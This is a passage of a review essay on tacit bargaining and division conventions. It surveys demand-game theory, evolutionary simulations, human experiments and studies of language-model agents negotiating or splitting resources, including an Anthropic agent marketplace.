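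The researchers should also ask each model what division it considers fair and what it expects the other player to demand, using separate conversations so that the questions do not influence the demands. If the shares the models consider fair for themselves add up to more than 100, the models disagree about fairness. If those shares are compatible but the demands are not, at least one model is demanding more than it considers fair, perhaps because it expects the other to give way. Every prompt should describe the opponent, the owner and the stakes in the same way, though later versions could vary these one at a time.

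Testing several sets of disagreement payoffs would show which rule the models follow. If the payoffs were 40 and 0, the favoured player's demand would show whether it follows the equal split or the equal-surplus split. If they were 60 and 0, an equal split would leave the favoured player worse off than no agreement, and people in Aberdeen rarely agreed to split equally then. A favoured model that still asked for half would probably be acting out of habit, and its opponent could safely ask for half as well.

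## How repeated play and training create a rule of division

The outcome of a single round between strangers depends on what each player already expects. Players who face many opponents can learn what to expect without communicating, because the demands they see help them predict later ones. Evolutionary game theory studies how such learning changes a population, assuming that higher-earning demands become more common.

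*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) uses a small version of the demand game in which players share 10 units and can ask for 3, 5 or 7. Suppose players meet at random, and let x, y and z be the proportions of the population that ask for 3, 5 and 7. On average, a demand of 3 earns 3, a demand of 5 earns 5(x + y) and a demand of 7 earns 7x.

Under the replicator dynamics, the most widely used rule for how a population changes, a demand becomes more common if it earns more than the average and less common if it earns less. If a third of players make each demand, asking for 3, 5 and 7 earns 3, 3.33 and 2.33 respectively. In the next generation, 38% of players ask for 5 and 27% ask for 7. Asking for 5 then earns even more, and eventually the whole population does it. But if only 10% of players ask for 5 at the start and the rest divide evenly between 3 and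 7, asking for 5 earns 2.75, less than either alternative, and dies out. The population settles into a mix in which three-sevenths ask for 3 and four-sevenths ask for 7, the same proportions as in the mixed equilibrium that Rasmusen mentions.

Both outcomes are stable. When everyone asks for half, a newcomer who asks for anything else earns less. In the mix, everyone averages 3, and a player who alone switches to asking for half earns less, as in Rasmusen's equilibrium.

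### How often half takes over

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, simulated a version with ten dimes, starting from 100,000 random populations:

| Where the population settled | Share of starts |
|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62.2% |
| A mix of 4 and 6 | 27.5% |
| A mix of 3 and 7 | 8.8% |
| A mix of 2 and 8 | 1.5% |
| A mix of 1 and 9 | 0.04% |

Asking for half prevailed more often than all the mixes combined. Among the mixes, those closest to half were the most common and the least wasteful. In the mix of 4 and 6, two-thirds of players ask for 4, one pair in nine reaches an impasse, and players average 4 instead of the 5 they would get if everyone asked for half.

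The economist Peyton Young showed that a population can escape from such a mix if its members occasionally try a demand at random. As these experiments become rarer, the share of time that the population spends at half approaches 100%, because moving away from half takes more simultaneous switches than moving to it. In a population of 10,000 where some players ask for 4 and the rest ask for 6, half becomes the best demand once 1,334 of those asking for 6 switch to 5 together. If everyone asks for half, more than 2,000 must switch together before any other demand earns more. Alexander and Skyrms find this explanation unsatisfying, because 1,334 people experimenting independently will hardly ever make the same change at once.

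They got a much stronger result by having players meet only fixed neighbours. Each of 10,000 players on a grid played its eight neighbours, then copied the most successful of them. Demanding half took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When players instead met eight random strangers each generation, it took over in only about 68% of runs.

Asking for half spreads because players who do it keep each other from switching. A player one row behind the edge of a patch of half-demanders has eight compatible neighbours and earns 40, while a player just outside the patch who asks for 6 has at least three incompatible neighbours and earns at most 30. Half-demanders at the edge therefore copy the player behind them and keep asking for half.

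Language models might get a similar benefit by meeting copies of themselves. Suppose that in the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, each player meets its own type with probability e and otherwise meets a random player. Players who demand 7 clash more often, so the mix adjusts until (1 − e)x equals 3/7, where x is the share of players who demand 3. A rare player who demands 5 then earns 5e + 15/7, which is more than 3 when e exceeds about 17%. But this only works if agents meet their own type by default. If they can choose their partners, those who demand 7 will look for those who demand 3, and the advantage of demanding 5 disappears.

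### Rules that favour one group

Agents can also learn without imitation. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000), each simulated agent remembers what its last several opponents demanded and makes the best reply to those demands, apart from an occasional random choice. Agents can again demand 30%, 50% or 70%.

An agent whose opponents have all demanded either 30 or 70 has no reason to demand 50, because that demand succeeds in exactly the same cases as a demand of 70 and earns less. In one simulation with 100 agents, a population of greedy (70) and modest (30) players therefore stayed that way for more than a billion periods, with each agent playing about once per period. Longer memory makes this pattern harder to escape. With only ten agents and a 10% rate of random choice, escape took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents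 remembered 13 opponents.

Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent one of two visible tags, such as a colour, which had no effect on payoffs. Agents kept separate memories of how each group behaved. Some populations settled on equal division both within and between groups. In others, one group learned to demand 70 from the other, which learned to demand only 30, while members of each group divided equally among themselves. This rule is stable because an agent that expects a demand of 70 does best by demanding 30. In still others, the disadvantaged group also failed to establish a rule among its own members.

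Unequal rules can persist even longer than the fractious mix. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long populations took to abandon such rules, because populations abandoned them so rarely, even with ten agents in each group.

LaCroix and O'Connor note that some of the earliest work with the demand game identified power as a reason one side gets more. In this model the two groups have equal power, and a visible difference and a few chance encounters are enough to produce an unequal division. For software agents, the developer's name could serve as the visible difference. If one company's models happened to meet accommodating opponents early, other agents might learn to give way to those models without anyone having decided that they should.

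### Conventions among people

Populations of people also develop unequal rules by accident, but the students in *On the Origin of Convention* (Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues, 1995) settled on equal division. They repeatedly divided a dollar with changing, anonymous partners. Each player chose a 60–40, 50–50 or 40–60 split, and a pair earned money only if both chose the same one. In each of two groups, seven people always played as Row and seven as Column, for 45 rounds. About four in five choices in the first five rounds were for 50–50, and in the last five rounds every pair divided equally. Most people seem to have arrived with this rule, so they had little to learn.

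The researchers then let players who asked for 60 still get 30 cents if the pair failed to match. Asking for half was now worthwhile only if at least 60% of opponents would do the same. Fewer than one in five opening choices were for half, and in 11 of 12 groups nobody was choosing it by the end.

In four of these groups, players had no fixed roles, never found a rule, and earned about 36 cents a round. In the other eight, each player was permanently Row or Column, and five of these groups developed a convention in which Column got 60 and Row got 40. The two roles had the same options and payoffs, so the labels worked much like the tags in Axtell's simulation.

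Even the winners earned no more under these conventions than they would have from an equal split, which would have paid everyone 50 cents a round from the start. Column players in the five groups averaged between 38 and 50 cents a round over the whole session, because both sides lost money while the rule was forming.

### Can people learn any rule?

In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tried to teach people a rule of division and then tested whether it lasted. Groups of 12 played a demand game for lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning $10. The total number of tickets depended on the division, because the first player could gain more than the second gave up. As a result, four principles of fairness each selected a different division.

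Everyone began with ten practice games against computer opponents whose demands gradually approached one of these divisions. They then played 40 games against each other, changing partners and roles. Before each game, the screen showed what the others had recently demanded. The table gives the distance, in tickets, between a group's typical demands and the division it had practised:

| Division practised | First player, second player | Distance at the start of real play | Distance at the end |
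|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 4.1, 4.1 | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Equal fractions of each player's maximum | 6.8, 3.4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash's solution | 8.4, 2.9 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Largest total | 9.9, 2.1 | 0.98 | 1.55 |

Players quickly adopted whichever division they had practised, but the equal division and the division with the largest total did not last. Binmore and colleagues had made the limit on demands slightly uncertain, as in Nash's smoothed game, so a player could raise their expected winnings by changing their demand slightly. Players kept making these small changes until they reached an equilibrium. Groups that had practised the equal division moved just as far from it without a display of the expected winnings from each demand.

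The starting point still affected where groups finished. If the final demands were close to the limit, the distances imply that groups trained on equal amounts finished near 6.7 and 3.4, while groups trained on the largest total finished near 8.5 and 2.8. The experiment had 12 exact equilibria in this region, and experience helped determine which one a group reached.

Afterwards, participants said what they considered fair. A group's median answer closely followed its median final demand, with a slope of almost exactly one. The link was much weaker for individuals, whose last demand explained only 14% of the variation in their answers. People seem to have based their idea of fairness partly on what their group had been doing, so a shared sense of fairness appears to be a result of coordination as well as a cause.

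Experience eroded equality in Binmore's game because equality conflicted with the players' incentives. It would not necessarily erode the equal split of a fixed sum. With 100 units and no disagreement payoffs, the first three principles in the table all select 50–50, and every division has the same total. A player who demands more than 50 when everyone else asks for 50 gets nothing.

### Taking turns

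Two people who meet repeatedly can also take turns. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2017), in *Real-Time Tacit Bargaining, Payoff Focality, and Coordination Complexity*, had 78 pairs of people share objects on a screen for four minutes at a time. A player earned money while they alone claimed an object, and neither player earned anything from an object while both claimed it.

When a single object was worth the same to both players, most pairs passed it back and forth and ended up with similar earnings. But they spent 24% of the time in dispute and together earned only 74% of what was available. With two objects, one worth four times as much as the other, pairs had more ways to share equally but earned only 65%. Coordinating can be harder when there are several possible fair rules instead of one.

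People also preferred a simple rule to a better one that was harder to follow. In one game, each player could earn 8 if one always kept the first object and the other always kept the second. Each could earn 10 if one player always held the second object and they took turns with the first. Only 2 of the 78 pairs came close to this, while 21 used the simple arrangement at least 60% of the time. Another 13 mostly used the opposite arrangement, which paid one player 6 and the other 20.

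Players were less drawn to equality when an equally simple alternative paid both of them more. In another game, pairs could earn either 7 each or 9 and 15 without taking turns. They chose the unequal arrangement almost two-thirds of the time and the equal one less than 8% of the time. A rule that emerges without messages apparently has to be easy to spot in the other player's behaviour, and elaborate schemes for equal earnings are hard to spot.

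### Training models to split

Language models can learn a rule from training as well as from the history of a game. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* to train models on Split No-Comm, a game of division without communication.

Two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each of several rounds. One kind of item is worth 10 apiece to the first agent and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second, and the third is worth the same to both. Both agents know these values. In each round, they state how many of each item they want and then see each other's claims.

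If the claims total more than ten hats, the game scales them down in proportion. When both agents claim ten, each gets five. When one claims ten and the other claims five, they get 6.7 and 3.3. Claiming more therefore never reduces an agent's share within a round, and a purely selfish agent claims everything.

Qwen, Llama and Gemma models learned to do exactly that when they trained against themselves with standard reinforcement learning. Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a method called Advantage Alignment. It also reinforces actions that help the opponent when the agent has recently been doing well, and discourages them when it has been doing badly, which tends to produce an agent that returns favours and punishes greed. The average earnings per round were:

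| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims everything | Claims everything | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Always cooperates | Claims everything | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment | Claims everything | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperates | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The cooperative program claimed all the items that were worth more to it, none of those worth more to the other agent, and half of the rest. Two such programs would earn 127.5 each, and the agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 86% of that maximum. They also lost very little to a greedy opponent, though they took advantage of one that always cooperated.

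The scaling rule limits how far these results apply to the demand game. Under this rule, two agents that each claim everything get half of each item and still earn 65% of the maximum. In a standard demand game, they would get nothing. An agent trained in that game against opponents that ask for half would have no reason to ask for more, because a larger demand would fail. Split No-Comm shows that training can remove cooperation when greed is rewarded, but not whether it would remove an equal split when greed causes an impasse. Training against cautious opponents is the greater danger, because asking for more would earn more under either rule.

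The same training can also produce different rules. With Advantage Alignment, two of eight runs produced greedy agents, although only the random seed differed between runs. Piche and colleagues always paired trained agents from the same seed, so the results do not show whether agents from different successful runs would share well with each other. An agent that has learned to punish greed might mistake an unfamiliar way of sharing for greed.

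### Adjusting to feedback

Most deployed agents do not retrain after every encounter, so they would have to form a rule by reading the game's history and adjusting. Maini and colleagues tested a similar skill in groups of 2 to 17 players. In each of up to 15 rounds, every player submits a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players cannot communicate or see each other's numbers, but after each round they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by exactly how much.

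In groups of two or three with exact feedback, people needed 4.3 rounds on average. Groups of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and prompt, and groups that mixed different models needed 13.8. But when small groups learned only whether the total was too high or too low, all the models finished faster than people.

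The models' main problem with exact feedback was that they overreacted to it. When a group's total was 10 too high, people together lowered their numbers by about 7.7 on average, while the models lowered theirs by about 13.9. People improved by 0.6 to 0.9 rounds with each additional game of the same type. The models mostly did not improve, even though their prompts included the results of all earlier games.

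Overreaction would be just as harmful in a repeated demand game. Suppose two players each ask for 60 out of 100. If each corrects for the whole excess of 20, both ask for 40 in the next round and leave 20 unclaimed. If each then corrects for the whole shortfall, they return to 60 and fail again. If each corrected for only half the error, both would ask for 50.

People partly avoided this problem because some players kept the same number and let others adjust. In the largest groups, 19% of players did this throughout a game with exact feedback. None of the models did. Maini and colleagues further trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to change its number less often.

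That remedy is less suitable when players have to divide something. In the number game, neither player cares which of them keeps still. But if two players each ask for 60 out of 100, the one who keeps still gets 60 and the one who adjusts gets 40, so both have a reason to wait for the other. A model trained to keep still would hold to its demand, and two copies could reach the same impasse in every round.

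These models are now much less capable than the best current ones, and newer models may adjust more carefully. But the results from the mixed groups suggest that better reasoning may not be enough, because a good adjustment depends on how much the other agents will adjust, and different models may tend to adjust by different amounts.

### Whose rule, and for how long

A rule that works in one population can fail in another. For example, two companies might each train agents in a simulated market where, by chance, the company's own agents learn to ask for 70 of 100 and outsiders learn to accept 30. Neither company would see an impasse in its tests, but when their agents met, both sides would ask for 70 and fail to agree. Asking for half is the safest rule to use in a new population because it does not depend on who belongs to which group, but an agent gains nothing by doing so against opponents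 that have learned to ask for 70.

Replacing a model can also change the rule, since two versions from the same developer may behave differently, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in the cat-and-dog game. An opponent that remembers the old version's play may keep making demands that suited the old version, and the new version may have no memory of the earlier games.

Such shifts are very unlikely in the evolutionary models, which assume that individuals experiment independently. Copies of a language model, however, all change together when the developer updates it. In the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, asking for 3 becomes better than asking for 5, or half, once more than 40% of opponents ask for 7. If one developer supplied more than 40% of the agents and its next model asked for 7, every other agent would immediately have reason to ask for 3. An update could also help a population escape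 the mix of 3 and 7. If just over 17% of all agents switched from 7 to 5 together, which independent experimenters might never do, 5 would become the best demand.

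## What messages and binding rules add

The rules in the last section took many games to form. Players who can talk or make binding commitments can often reach the same result in one game. Comparing their games with those where players can do neither shows how much players lose without these options.

In the battle of the sexes game run by Russell Cooper and coauthors, pairs reached Row's preferred match in 19% of plain games and in 62% of games where Row chose first. When Row could send Column one non-binding message about its intended choice, pairs reached that match in 96% of games, according to the review by Isoni and colleagues. Choosing first raised the rate by 43 percentage points, and the message raised it by another 34.

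Column also gained from the message. It received the smaller payoff of 200 points in 96% of games, which averages 192 points per game, compared with 150 in the mixed equilibrium.

A one-way message works well because only one player speaks. If both speak at once, their messages can clash just as their choices can. Joseph Farrell modelled this case in 1987, and his reasoning applies to the game with payoffs of 10 and 5. Suppose each player announces one of the two matches. If the announcements agree, they play that match, and otherwise they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, worth 3.33 to each. Let a be the chance that a player announces their favourite. Announcing it earns 10(1 − a) + 3.33a on average, and announcing the other match earns 5a + 3.33(1 − a). The two are equal when a = 0.8.

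Each player's expected payoff is then 4.67, and the match rate rises from 44% to 62%. A second round of announcements after a clash raises the expected payoff to 4.98. Further rounds bring it closer to 5 but never above 5, so two players who both hold out for the larger share do no better on average than if each had accepted the smaller one.

### Ninety seconds of open claims

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, let people bargain openly over the discs on the bargaining table. Each of the 312 participants could see the other player's claims and change their own for up to 90 seconds. An agreement became binding when both players ticked a box. If they never did, the claims on the screen at the deadline counted. The table compares efficiency with the silent version of the game, averaging the two sets of open sessions:

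| Disc values | Silent, neutral layout | Silent, closeness cue | Open, neutral layout | Open, closeness cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 47% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| 6:5 | 49% | 65% | 97% | 97% |
| 8:3 | 46% | 51% | 79% | 76% |

When the discs were worth £6 and £5, open bargaining doubled efficiency in the neutral layout, and the closeness cue then did not raise it further. When they were worth £8 and £3, between a fifth and a quarter of pairs still earned nothing. Most failures to agree happened because both players insisted on the larger share.

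The cue still affected who got more. In the silent 6:5 game, the rates at which people claimed the nearer disc imply that each player got the disc nearer to them in about 92% of agreements. In the open game the figure was 66%, compared with the 50% expected if the cue had no effect. At 8:3 it was only 55%.

Players mostly chose a division that used every disc, and among those divisions they chose the most equal one. With discs worth £4, £3 and £4 and no cue, 79% of pairs agreed on £7 and £4, while 7% took £4 each and left the £3 disc. When the cue suggested £3 and £7 but an equal split was possible, none of the 72 pairs followed the cue, and 82% divided equally.

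Schelling expected labels to matter more than this. He argued that open bargaining with a deadline must end in a silent game, because at the last moment neither player has time to reply. If both know how a cue would settle that silent game, neither should accept less beforehand than the cue would give them. The deadline did matter, since many pairs agreed in the final seconds. In 16% of all games, a pair earned money without sealing an agreement, nearly always after someone changed a claim in the last five seconds. But most pairs settled long before then, often with one player accepting the smaller share when they could have waited.

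Open bargaining also reduced impasses in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment with unequal disagreement payoffs, though one pair in five still failed to agree. In both experiments, players could both exchange proposals and make binding agreements, so the results do not show how much each feature contributed.

### A shared coin

Two players who see the same coin toss can do much better than the players who exchange messages in Farrell's model. In the 10-and-5 game, they could agree to choose the first player's favourite on heads and the second's on tails. They would then match every time, and each would average 7.5. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because the player who loses the toss gets 5 by following it and nothing by ignoring it, provided the other player follows it.

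Players can also toss a coin to settle a dispute between two ideas of fairness. In the 40-and-0 example, tossing a coin between 70/30 and 50/50 gives them 60 and 40 on average and avoids the average loss of 20 units they would incur if each picked a rule at random. But they must first agree to the toss, and each would rather use the rule that favours them.

Software agents could use any number that both can read, such as the last digit of an order number, as their coin flip, but they also have to agree on what it means. If Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had both seen the same light in the cat-and-dog game, they would have read it in opposite ways. With a random signal, the players have to agree on how to read it instead of on a division, which is easier only if they have settled the reading beforehand or one reading stands out.

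### Committing first

A player who can make a binding choice and show it to the other gets the larger share. In the 10-and-5 game, that player commits to their favourite and gets 10, because the other does best by accepting 5. In a demand game over 100 units, a player who commits to 99 leaves the other to choose between 1 and nothing. But if both players commit this way at the same moment, both get nothing.

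The option to commit can make both players worse off. Suppose two players would toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets 5 if neither committed, which is worth 7.5 to each on average. If each can privately decide to commit before the toss, committing earns 10 instead of 7.5 when the other player waits, but nothing instead of 5 when the other player also commits. In the mixed equilibrium, each player commits a third of the time, so both commit in one game in nine, and each earns 6.67 on average, less than the 7.5 they would get without the option.

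People gain less from committing first than this theory suggests. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, had 60 students in Berlin divide 100 units in each of 60 rounds, with changing partners. The first player named a demand, and the second player saw it with a known probability, w. A second player who saw the demand could accept or reject it. One who did not see it named a demand too, as in a standard demand game. Risk dominance predicts that selfish first players will ask for 100/(2 − w), which rises from 50 when nobody sees the demand to 100 when everybody does. The results were:

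| Chance that the demand is seen | Predicted first demand | Average first demand | Rejected when seen | Incompatible when unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0% | 7% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1% | 5% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 11% | 38% |
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 22% | 43% |

A visible commitment seems to have gained first players nothing. They demanded more when the second player was likely to see the demand, but far less than predicted, and many second players still refused. Both players got nothing in 6% of games when the chance of the demand being seen was 10%, and in 24% when it was 90%. If the failed demands were of average size, first players earned about 47 units in the first case and 44 in the second. Larger demands probably failed more often, so the second figure is likely too high.

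When the second player was unlikely to see the demand, going first brought almost no advantage either. When the chance of seeing it was 10%, first players asked for 50.3 on average, and second players who had not seen the demand asked for 49.5. In Cooper's game, merely going first had won Row the larger share far more often. The results most likely differ because Cooper's players had no equal split to choose, so the order of play was the best cue they had.

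### Accepting an unfair demand some of the time

When one player commits to taking 60 out of 100, the other has two simple options, each with a drawback. Accepting rewards the demand, so others will make it again. Refusing loses the whole 100 for both players, even if the first player honestly believes that 60 is fair.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests an intermediate rule, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose a fair agreement gives each player 12 and no agreement gives each 8. A player should refuse a bargain of 11 for themselves and 13 for the other, but can accept 10 for themselves and 11 for the other, because nobody gains by pushing for it.

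A later version achieves this by randomizing the response. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that applies it to a $10 division, quotes Yudkowsky's instruction to accept a 6:4 split with slightly less than 5/6 probability. With 100 units, a player who demands 60 then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so asking for half is better. The responder expects about 33, compared with nothing from a flat refusal. A demand of 90 is accepted with probability just under 5/9, so the player making it again expects less than 50.

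More generally, suppose a player demands x, would get f from the fair division and gets d after an impasse. The demand does not pay as long as the other accepts it with a probability below

(f − d)/(x − d).

The other player therefore needs to refuse less often when an impasse hurts the player making the demand more. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) works through a game of chicken in which a fair coin toss is worth 2 to each player, winning is worth 5 and a collision is worth -100. The formula gives 102/105 as the highest probability of giving in that doesn't reward the threat, so standing firm 3% of the time is enough.

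The rule wastes much more of the surplus in the 40-and-0 example. Suppose the favoured player demands 70 and the other considers 50 fair. The formula gives an acceptance probability of (50 − 40)/(70 − 40), or one-third, so the other player must refuse two-thirds of the time. The other player then averages 10 units, and the pair loses 40 of the 60-unit surplus. Unequal disagreement payoffs therefore make the rule wasteful in a case where honest players are likely to disagree about fairness.

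The rule deters greed only if the other player knows about it in advance. A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) points out that turning down $2 from someone who cannot predict your response just costs you $2. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-person account of announcing the rule beforehand. The employee told their employer that they would stay for certain after the best performance rating, with 90% probability after an average one, and with 50% probability after the worst. They received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The employer did not see the roll, so the employee could have lied about the result.

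A refusal must also be final. Suppose a player demands 90 and, if refused, can then offer 50, which the other player will accept. The first player gets 90 about five-ninths of the time and 50 otherwise, for an average of about 72. A player who follows the rule therefore has to be able to refuse later offers, even fair ones.

*How to give in to threats* recommends giving in with the same probability whether or not the other player has already committed, since giving in more often to commitments would encourage them. The hardest objection, raised by a critic in the comments, is that the player making the demand has the same reason to ignore the rule and demand 60 anyway. If each side waits for the other to adapt, they are back in a game of chicken, although the rule makes collisions less frequent.

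None of this applies directly to a silent demand game, because the rule is a response to a demand, and players who choose at the same time have not seen one.

### Models that exchange offers

Language models reach agreements fairly often when they can make several offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program. Players traded coloured chips over nine turns in groups of three, and each group contained only people, copies of one model or copies of the program. For most colours, players knew what a chip was worth to them but not what it was worth to the others. They could propose, accept and decline trades, but could not write messages.

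The program used Bayesian updating to estimate the others' values from their responses, then proposed the trade it expected to gain most from. It achieved the largest total gains, 74% of the theoretical maximum in the simplest version, even though the others often rejected its proposals. GPT-4o achieved about as much as people did, and Gemini achieved less.

People and GPT-4o earned similar amounts but proposed different trades. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which is visibly equal but ignores what the chips are worth, much like the equal division of chips in Roth's experiments. Neither model showed this tendency. Both made proposals that others readily accepted, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lowered the group's total gains. Similar earnings are therefore not enough to show that players share a standard.

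The program's success would not carry over to a demand game, because a rejected trade uses up only one of nine turns, whereas incompatible demands end the game. Both models are also old, and their successors may be less cautious.

Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, compared an even older model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with a standard theory of haggling. Two copies played a buyer and a seller who took turns to name a price. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of this situation, the players know each other's limits and their shares depend on how patient they are. Let a deal one round later be worth a fraction b of its present value to the buyer and s to the seller. If the seller makes the first offer, the seller's share of the surplus is

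(1 − b)/(1 − bs).

With b and s both at 0.9, the seller gets 53%. If the buyer is less patient and b falls to 0.8, the seller gets 71%.

When each copy knew the other's limit, the results resembled the theory. The seller's share stayed roughly constant as the seller's costs changed, sellers benefited from going first, and telling a copy it was busy and wanted to close quickly shifted the price. This was a lenient test because Deng and colleagues estimated the copies' patience from the agreed prices instead of giving the copies numerical values for it.

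When neither copy knew the other's limit, they traded about 92% of the time. On average, the price was about 9% of the surplus away from the midpoint between the two limits, which would split the surplus equally. Neither copy could have calculated that midpoint at the start, so they must have approached it by exchanging offers.

One of their successful negotiations shows why this is poor evidence about silent play. The seller needed at least $1,000 and the buyer could pay up to $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and the buyer at $1,000, so there would have been no sale if these had been their only demands. The models reached a deal because each could revise its price after a refusal. With such revisions, models could often reach deals even if their opening demands nearly always clashed.

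### A market run by agents

The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, without consulting the employees once trading had begun. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees exchanged real goods according to the deals made in one of the Opus-only versions.

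In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They had listed more than 500 items, so most did not sell. The unsold share doesn't measure how often bargaining failed, since some items may have gone unsold because nobody wanted them. Counting the cases where two agents could not agree on a price requires knowing how many negotiations began. In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Opus agents were also 7 percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that difference was not statistically significant.

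The evidence on unequal deals is clearer. For items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus negotiated for the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The owners did not notice the imbalance. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. A market can apparently favour one side and still draw few complaints, so satisfaction is a bad substitute for measuring the shares.

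Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by owners who gave those instructions. This suggests that such instructions do little harm when agents can talk, because an agent that opens too high can come down. They might still do harm if the agent could name only one price.

In one conversation about the bicycle, the seller's agent asked for $75 and the buyer's agent offered $55. The seller's agent then suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. They divided the gap equally, but that gap existed only because both had already named a price. If each agent had made a single demand without communicating, and those demands had been $75 and $55, there would have been no sale.
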